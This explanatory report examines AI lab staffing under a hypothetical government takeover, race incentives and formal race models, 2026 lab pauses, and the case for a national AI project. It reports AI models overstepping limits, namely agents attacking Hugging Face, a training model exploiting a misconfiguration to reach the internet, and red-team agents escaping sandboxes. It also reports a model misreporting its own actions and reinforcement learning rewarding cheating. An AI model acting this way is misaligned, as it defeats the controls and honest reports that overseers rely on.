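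With rare and limited exceptions, only US citizens can hold a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Investigators also look at an applicant's relatives and financial ties abroad, and a top-secret clearance often takes many months. If the government classified a lab's main research, some of the people who understood it best could not legally continue working on it. The government could classify only the military applications, but then most of the secrets that matter to a rival would remain unclassified.

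jhallard expects officials to use these rules to move staff around. They could require clearances for some kinds of AI work and exempt the companies they favour, or renew visas faster for those companies' employees. The government would gain influence over people it could not hire. But researchers who felt that their right to stay in the country depended on their employer's politics might go abroad, and jhallard thinks such pressure could do more damage than seizing chips or data.

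### How the Army got its physicists

Groves faced much less competition for staff. Most physicists worked for universities, which paid modest salaries, and many had already turned to war research. No company was offering to make nuclear physicists rich. Anyone who wanted to work on a chain reaction in 1943 had to join the government's project, because it had the uranium.

The scientists also had a strong reason to join. Hans Bethe had lost his university post in Germany under the Nazi race laws, and Enrico Fermi had left Italy after similar laws threatened his Jewish wife. They feared that former colleagues were building the same bomb for Hitler. When Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he resigned. Many others left soon after Japan surrendered, and Oppenheimer stepped down as director in October 1945.

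The Army also made exceptions to its security rules. Groves ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer in July 1943 over the objections of security officers, who distrusted him because of his links with communists. A modern government could make exceptions too, but at some risk. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

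Some AI researchers see China as a serious threat, while others fear the technology itself or how their own government might use it. An attack on the United States could quickly unite them against a common enemy. Without one, a state project would be asking researchers to give up money, colleagues and the freedom to publish for a cause that many doubt.

### When staff object to military work

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The protest changed Google's conduct for several years, but the Pentagon found other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

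The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted new letters from employees at other AI companies. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic's limits on military use, and more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for similar limits. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. Employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning, and managers know this.

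Staff have the most power when they can credibly threaten to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they risked little by making the threat. Altman returned to his job within five days. A government that took over a single lab would face the same problem, because every competitor would offer the lab's staff jobs.

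The Cairo Review lists an employee revolt against defence work among the events that could lead Washington to seek legal powers over a lab instead of waiting for another supplier.

### A takeover on Monday

If the government took over one leading lab and its legal basis survived the first court hearings, what would the government still have a month later?

A government that took over a lab would have the model weights, if the cloud companies storing them cooperated. It would also have the code and the records of past experiments, but these would be much less useful without the people who knew which results to trust. It would be renting most of the data centres, and if it drove away the lab's customers, it would have to find the money for the rent elsewhere.

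Most of the staff would probably stay, because they have mortgages and shares that they receive in instalments. A foreign worker on the common H-1B visa also usually has only 60 days to find another sponsor after leaving a job. In a detailed fictional scenario, jhallard expects three or four important people to leave over the first month or so of serious coercion, starting with senior researchers in alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). In the scenario, the remaining staff stop working late and write more memos to protect themselves, and managers reorganise the teams that lost their leaders, which slows down everyone else.

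The model itself might also be an obstacle. In the same scenario, Claude's training makes it refuse to help with automated killing or to sort intercepted messages, so officials need the staff to retrain it rather than simply remove a filter. The staff eventually comply, but the retraining takes twice as long as usual.

How long the lab would stay ahead depends on how much it slowed down. Suppose it starts three months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it stops improving altogether, the lead lasts three months. If it works at half the competitor's speed, it loses half a month of lead every month, so the lead lasts six. In early 2026 jhallard put Chinese labs about seven months behind the American frontier, which at half speed would give the seized lab 14 months. Former employees who joined competitors would shorten all these times. Unreleased models would lengthen them, and Anthropic had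 three that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

If the government took over every American frontier lab at once, researchers could no longer move to a rival American lab. The state would be nearly the only employer with enough chips, much as it was nearly the only one with the resources to build a bomb in 1943. Researchers could still move abroad, start something smaller or retire on their savings. The project would also lose the competition that had pushed each lab to move quickly. A takeover of one lab or all of them would go much better if staff supported it, during a war or after a frightening accident. Some of the lab employees who petitioned the government in July 2026 might even welcome state control if its purpose was caution.

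### If Claude does the research

These estimates assume that a lab cannot do without its researchers, and the labs are working to change that. According to Zvi's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centres on automating AI research. jhallard thinks success would make a takeover easier, because a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable people can fall apart under pressure. A lab in which 15 executives supervise automated research would resemble a defence contractor, and governments know how to pressure executives. Over a long enough period, the most likely outcome may be that officials wait until the staff matter less.

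In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leads" is AL4, meaning the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic classified the work from internal messages and documents, and none of it reached AL5.

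The 26% is limited evidence. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure measures the share of work at a certain level, not how much that work mattered. For example, choosing which model to train next could be a tiny share of the work and still decide whether the lab keeps its lead.

People also slow down the work that Claude does. Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part. If the 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74).

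Better evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Most of the help came from AI assisting people, which fits the small effect that the "led" work could have had alone.

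The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when they include other labs' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, whereas much of a lab's tacit knowledge concerns problems without them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much.

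Employees' impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up progress. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models improved only about twice as fast. Both could be true, since a person can finish many more small tasks without bringing the next model much closer. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier survey at Anthropic, had already warned that such answers are badly calibrated and that the survey's sample was small.

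Others think the change is coming fast. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a simple extrapolation from METR's results puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. But an extrapolation from one year of data at one company could easily be wrong, and McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

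For now, automation seems to be making experienced staff more valuable. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* says that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026, and that managers increasingly look for judgement and independence. The company tripled in size in a year, so it was still hiring many people. A government that seized the lab in late 2026 would depend heavily on a smaller proportion of its staff.

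If AI later takes over researchers' judgement as well, their resignations and open letters will lose most of their influence. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A government with the model weights and enough chips could keep them working even if the human researchers left. Someone who stole the weights could run the same agents, but only as many as their own chips could support.

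## How commercial incentives shape what is built and released

An AI lab that spends tens of billions of dollars a year has to build things people will pay for, and it earns more if it releases them before its rivals do. If a model causes serious harm, the lab bears only part of the loss. Economists would expect a company in this position to take more risk than is good for everyone else.

### Coding and agents first

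Software became the first large business market for frontier AI partly because it suits the way labs train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. A computer can check immediately whether a program runs correctly, but nobody has an equally quick test for sound judgement. Programmers' time is also expensive, so employers gain a lot from a tool that saves it, and labs can use the same tool in their own research.

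Agents are the next step because an AI that works unattended saves employees more time than one that answers questions. OpenAI intended GPT-6.1 Astra to complete complex tasks with less human help, according to 吕's *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, for financial models, slides and spreadsheets, in a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers.

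The qualities that sell an agent can also make it hard to control. An agent that keeps trying when blocked will finish more work, but it may treat a security restriction as one more obstacle. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it reinforces cheating that earns a model a higher score.

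### Release dates

A lab earns most from a model while it is the best available, which may be only a few months, so every extra week of testing costs the lab sales. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies often cut short planned safety evaluations when a competitor announces a breakthrough. If they all do this, each tests less than it would like and none gains an advantage over the others.

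The leading labs watch each other. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026, the day OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's stock market debut. These dates do not show that either lab skipped any tests, and Anthropic did hold back one model, Mythos, from February to June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

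A lab that delays releasing a model can still use it, a practice called *internal deployment*. In Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen unnamed sources describe models at both companies that are far more powerful than anything on sale. Some staff want to keep such models inside the labs for good, and others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A lab that keeps a model internal loses sales but can still use it to build the next one.

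### Secrecy and spending on safety

Labs keep their training methods secret because competitors would copy them. This secrecy sometimes protects the public too. Anthropic added filters to Sonnet 5.5 to make distillation harder, which protects its revenue and may slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Commercial and public interests diverge when a lab learns something about safety that would also help a rival build a better model. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are an example.

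Labs have less commercial reason to hide a software flaw, since disclosing it gives away little of their lead. After OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in open-source programs that autumn, the company reported them to the programs' maintainers, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The embarrassment of admitting a failure still discourages disclosure.

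Safety research competes with other work for chips and staff. A company will readily pay for safety work that its customers notice, such as keeping an agent from deleting their files. It has less reason to pay for research that mainly protects people who are not its customers, or that will matter only for much more capable models.

Recruitment gives labs another motive to adopt responsible practices. Amodei, quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always became more interested in the practice, and he calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". Zvi replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

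### A $10 trillion accident and a $1 trillion company

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $50 billion and carry a 2% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion. But the company is worth $1 trillion, and its owners cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is only $20 billion. The release leaves them about $30 billion better off on average, so they go ahead.

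In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside an activity. In this example, $180 billion of the expected harm is external. The threat of lawsuits cannot make the company take that harm into account, because a court can take only what the company has. The company would need to be worth $2.5 trillion for its own expected loss to match its $50 billion gain.

The example so far leaves out the model's users, who may gain far more than they pay. The company does not capture that extra benefit. If it kept only 2.2% of the total gain, Nordhaus's estimate for American innovation as a whole, its $50 billion would imply a total gain of about $2.3 trillion. That exceeds the $200 billion expected harm, so the release would benefit society on average. The same is true whenever the company's $50 billion is less than a quarter of the total gain, because the total then exceeds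 $200 billion. A company can therefore be too willing to take risks and also too reluctant to fund useful research.

However, this calculation often makes a release look better than it is. Some of the company's $50 billion may come from customers who switch from a rival's nearly identical product, which benefits society very little. The alternative to releasing a model now is also usually to release it later, rather than never.

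Suppose three more months of testing would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, but would cost the company $15 billion in profit and users $40 billion in benefits. The delay would be well worth it for society, which would avoid $100 billion of expected harm at a cost of $55 billion. But the company would refuse, because its own expected loss would fall by only $10 billion, less than the profit it would give up. Even if everyone agreed that the model should eventually be released, they would still disagree about those few months of testing.

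### The race to the precipice

How much a delay harms a company depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

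A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. Winning rather than seeing a rival succeed is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*),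 or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero at complete safety. It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take more risks because they have no other way to win. If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to be only reckless enough to deter the team in second place, so a close race is the most dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

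| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is highly capable and has no need to cut corners. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

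It is never more dangerous for developers to know no one's capability, including their own, than for each to know only its own (private knowledge) or everyone's (public knowledge). Frontier labs know a lot about each other's capability because they can test each other's products on the day of release, although they know less about unreleased models. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity between developers is low and skill matters little.

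The model has one race with one winner, and it leaves out earnings along the way, customers who avoid unsafe products, and regulators who intervene. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever causes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a catastrophe shared in this way does not affect each racer's decision about when to move. A company that expects to suffer anyway if its rival causes the disaster gains little protection by letting the rival go first.

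### A common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that race for a prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each lab divides its chips between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, if the labs race, and 69 months, with a 4.1% chance, if one rule sets the same research share for all of them.

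Gan finds that a common rule to slow down would reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than a rule on safety spending alone. If every lab had to devote 25% of its chips to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. A common rule would also achieve much more than one lab slowing down alone, because that lab's rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

These numbers illustrate how the incentives interact and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their chips into research, then sets the strength of the commercial contest to make that choice sensible for them. He attributes 65% of the extra danger to the contest (44% if the starting risk is 25%), but that share depends on his assumption about how fast labs race. The common rule serves the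 labs' joint interests and leaves out those of customers, who might lose a great deal by waiting several more years.

Gan also finds that openness can slow the race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes it more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, teams learn how far their rivals have got, so they can judge when a risk might be worth taking. In Gan's ideal case, every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, so no lab can gain a lead. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

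### What the labs did in 2026

Both models imply that a lab will be reluctant to hold back alone, and a change in Anthropic's own rules is consistent with this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and earlier versions promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

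Yet both leading labs stopped some of their work later that year. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

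GPT-6.1 Astra's developer confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model as planned. According to 吕, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two important safety tests. It did not always report its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its permitted task. Jain told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI first had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems, and ANI reports that some of the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. It did not announce this until 23 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais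 para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another model, for everyday conversation, six days later.

Anthropic slowed down again in the autumn, when it delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, who announced the delay on 30 November, wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and similar projects. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The pretraining delay was still in force in early December.

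OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence against the theory than they first appear. The company had just suffered embarrassing security failures that could have driven away customers and brought regulation, so even a company that cared only about profit would have had reason to stop and fix them. The shelved model is better evidence, since OpenAI gave up a launch over problems it had found in its own tests. But profit could explain that decision too, because customers dislike agents that exceed their instructions and misreport what they have done.

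Anthropic said no incident had prompted its delay, which makes the delay the harder case for the theory to explain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But as techtrenches.dev points out, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for both the original and new dates. The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

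It is less clear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between models and would use its chips to refine the ones it had, which is plausible given its three unreleased models. Another commenter observed that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. Investors did not seem worried. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

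So the labs will accept short delays, particularly after a failure or when a close rival has also slowed down. No leading lab has yet stopped for long while its competitors continued, which is the situation the race models describe. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety in that situation.

### Calls to slow down together

People inside the labs have increasingly asked for a slowdown that applies to everyone. In July 2026, lab employees asked the government to help with this in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to help build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a more capable system might do.

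An Anthropic co-founder proposed that labs first admit embedded evaluators, then that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, so that China could not use the time to catch up. Some agreements between competitors might be illegal without government support, so the labs cannot arrange all of this themselves.

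Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for a slowdown. Musk's support was narrower. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta would also have more to lose than the leading companies from a rule that slowed everyone, since it is trying to catch up.

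President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The White House accord that six technology companies signed at the end of September provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race.

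By November the proposals had become more specific. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs agree on a limit for model capability and exceed it only once they can monitor their models better. One of his measures is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports OpenAI's test results on its own code, using a logarithmic version in which lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and Pachocki thinks unknown new abilities could appear at 0.68 to 0.70. But labs use different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining score, so a lab could stay within such a limit and still improve its models.

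In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a power to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to techtrenches.dev, he also wants every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

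Sceptics point out that the companies asking for rules are already ahead, and that rules might help them stay there. That is a good reason to examine the details of each rule, but the request can still be sincere, because a lab that would slow down only if its rivals did has reason to want a law that applies to all of them.

### Would a government race more carefully?

A government has some reasons to be more careful than a company. It counts harm to all its citizens, and it does not have to sell a model to pay for the next one. If a quarter of the $10 trillion in harm in the earlier example fell on its own country, it would count an expected loss of $50 billion, whereas the company counts $20 billion. It would also count the benefits to users.

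But a government would still ignore the harm to foreigners, and it might expect a much larger gain. If officials thought that using the model would cut the risk of losing a $5 trillion contest by five percentage points, they would value that at $250 billion, which is more than the expected harm to the entire world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that a race between states would leave less time for safety research and increase secrecy.

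The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough way to compare a race between states with a race between companies. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Two states that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) run the same risk as five companies with an enmity of 0.4. Replacing several companies with one national project would make the world safer only if it reduced the number of competitors by a larger factor than it raised their enmity. Enmity could exceed 1 if a government preferred a disaster to its enemy's success, but the model leaves out this case.

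During the Manhattan Project, the race with Germany encouraged haste, and secrecy kept Congress from questioning the risks. An AI race between governments could also make war between great powers more likely, as EA Forum's *ai race* notes.

Unlike companies, governments can negotiate limits with each other and enforce them at home. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is more likely if both sides fear losing control of the technology more than losing the race, and if each can check that the other has stopped. In autumn 2026, the US government was still talking mainly about winning the race.

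## Arguments for and against a single government project

Advocates of a single government project argue that AI that could decide the outcome of a war is close, and that private labs cannot stop a foreign state from stealing it. They also argue that pooling the country's chips would put the United States further ahead, that China will run such a project anyway, and that an elected government has a better right to this power than a chief executive does. These claims are partly independent, so a reader can accept several of them and still reject the project.

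Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of the argument for a single project in *Situational Awareness*. He mainly forecasts that officials will not let a start-up build superintelligence, whether or not a state project is a good idea. He expects the labs to merge "voluntarily" and, together with the cloud companies, to form a joint venture with the government or work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He doesn't expect literal nationalization. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) asked more than 100 specialists how such a project could work. They leave open whether the government should own it.

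### Is decisive AI close?

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would speed up every kind of weapons research, so that a lead of months could decide a war and today's American arsenal would be obsolete by the early 2030s. Some opponents of a government project accept much of this. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. An AI-designed cyberweapon might let a state dominate rivals whose nuclear weapons still protected them from conquest. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that protection, for example by revealing hidden submarines and mobile launchers or stopping their missiles.

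A monopoly is much harder to achieve than dominance. The attacker would have to find or stop almost every nuclear weapon, because one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. It would also have to build and test the sensors and interceptors before anyone reacted, and manufacturing them would take time even with a superintelligence. AI could therefore matter enormously in war even if a lead of a few months were not decisive. In that case the government could buy it from private companies, as it buys other weapons. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which Aschenbrenner himself points out cost more than the Manhattan Project.

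Timing is also a problem. Harris and Harris wrote in April 2025 that work on a secure, gigawatt-scale data centre might have to begin within months, but also that essential infrastructure takes years to build. If superintelligence is a year away, a new project will be too late, and if it is fifteen years away, the government has time to try regulation first. The argument for a crash programme is therefore strongest when the technology is a few years off and officials already believe it is coming.

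### Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner attached dates to his forecast in June 2024, so some of it can be compared with events.

| Forecast | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI earns large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026 | Roughly right: OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined third-quarter revenue of $27 billion, a rate of $108 billion a year |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Partly right: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 |
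| Washington asks around 2026 or 2027 whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Early: a congressional commission recommended one in November 2024 |
| The leading labs merge | Has not happened: they still compete, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power | Has not happened: Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office |
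| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site by "late 26/27/28" | Has not happened, but there is still time |

His predictions about the technology and the money have been largely accurate, but his predictions about the government's response have so far been poor. One reason is that private investors paid for the chips, so nobody had to ask Congress for trillions of dollars. The government became more involved in 2026 through voluntary testing, a temporary restriction on one Anthropic model and Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, but none of these measures pools the labs' resources.

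Aschenbrenner expects the shift to a government project to come suddenly, as in March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down, and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP, within weeks. If so, a lack of visible movement by December 2026 would be weak evidence against his forecast. That makes the forecast hard to test before its deadline, and his loose description of the project makes it harder. A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2028, most of the leading labs' chips and researchers are under one leadership that the government has chosen. More testing and more defence contracts would not meet this test.

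In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also discourages mergers. A government that wants control for security reasons can get it through contracts and partnerships with several companies.

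### Weights that a foreign state could steal

Aschenbrenner considers security almost a sufficient reason for a government project. If a lab cannot protect its model weights, rivals can steal them and benefit from its work. RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, has defined five levels of protection. A lab at level three can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a determined state takes level four or five. In September 2024, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached level three.

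Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole leading models' weights. One researcher described a running joke at their lab that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work. Harris and Harris also fear that the Chinese government may know more about a lab's newest model than the American government does, since American agencies do not spy on American companies. In the worst case they describe, China copies a nearly finished system, quietly sabotages the original and finishes its own copy.

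Much of this evidence is anonymous, and the two authors redacted some of it. The public cases they list include a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, but no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Estimates from 2026 put Chinese labs seven to nine months behind, a longer gap than one would expect if China regularly stole the best models, though it might keep a stolen model for its intelligence services. There is strong evidence that labs are vulnerable, but weaker evidence that China has already stolen from all of them.

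Belfield writes that protecting a lab against a state would mean staff working in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones or ordinary office software. Investigators would examine their finances and relationships, and staff might need permission to attend a conference abroad. A lab that did this alone would fall behind its competitors and lose staff to them. American employers also cannot legally discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. So the state probably has to act, but it could impose the same rules on every lab and lend them its own experts. Davidson and Hadshar think this could be enough, though they admit they are not security specialists.

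Merging the labs would leave fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But a larger project has more people and buildings, and foreign spies would try sooner and harder to get into it if it were the only one. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to help more against terrorists and small states than against China. A government project would also begin with the same suspect hardware as the companies. Harris and Harris point out that Chinese factories make important data-centre components and that most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

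This is the best of the five arguments for state involvement. It supports compulsory security measures at every lab, but it supports a government takeover only if labs cannot protect their models even with the government's help.

### What pooling the chips would buy

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed that for three years the government would spend the same share of GDP as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo programme, which they put at 0.8%.

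| Assumption | Multiply by | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | | $244 billion |
| Three years, with each dollar buying 30% more computing every year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | $974 billion at first-year prices |
| Share of the budget that buys hardware | 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Computing per dollar, based on Nvidia's H100 chip | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
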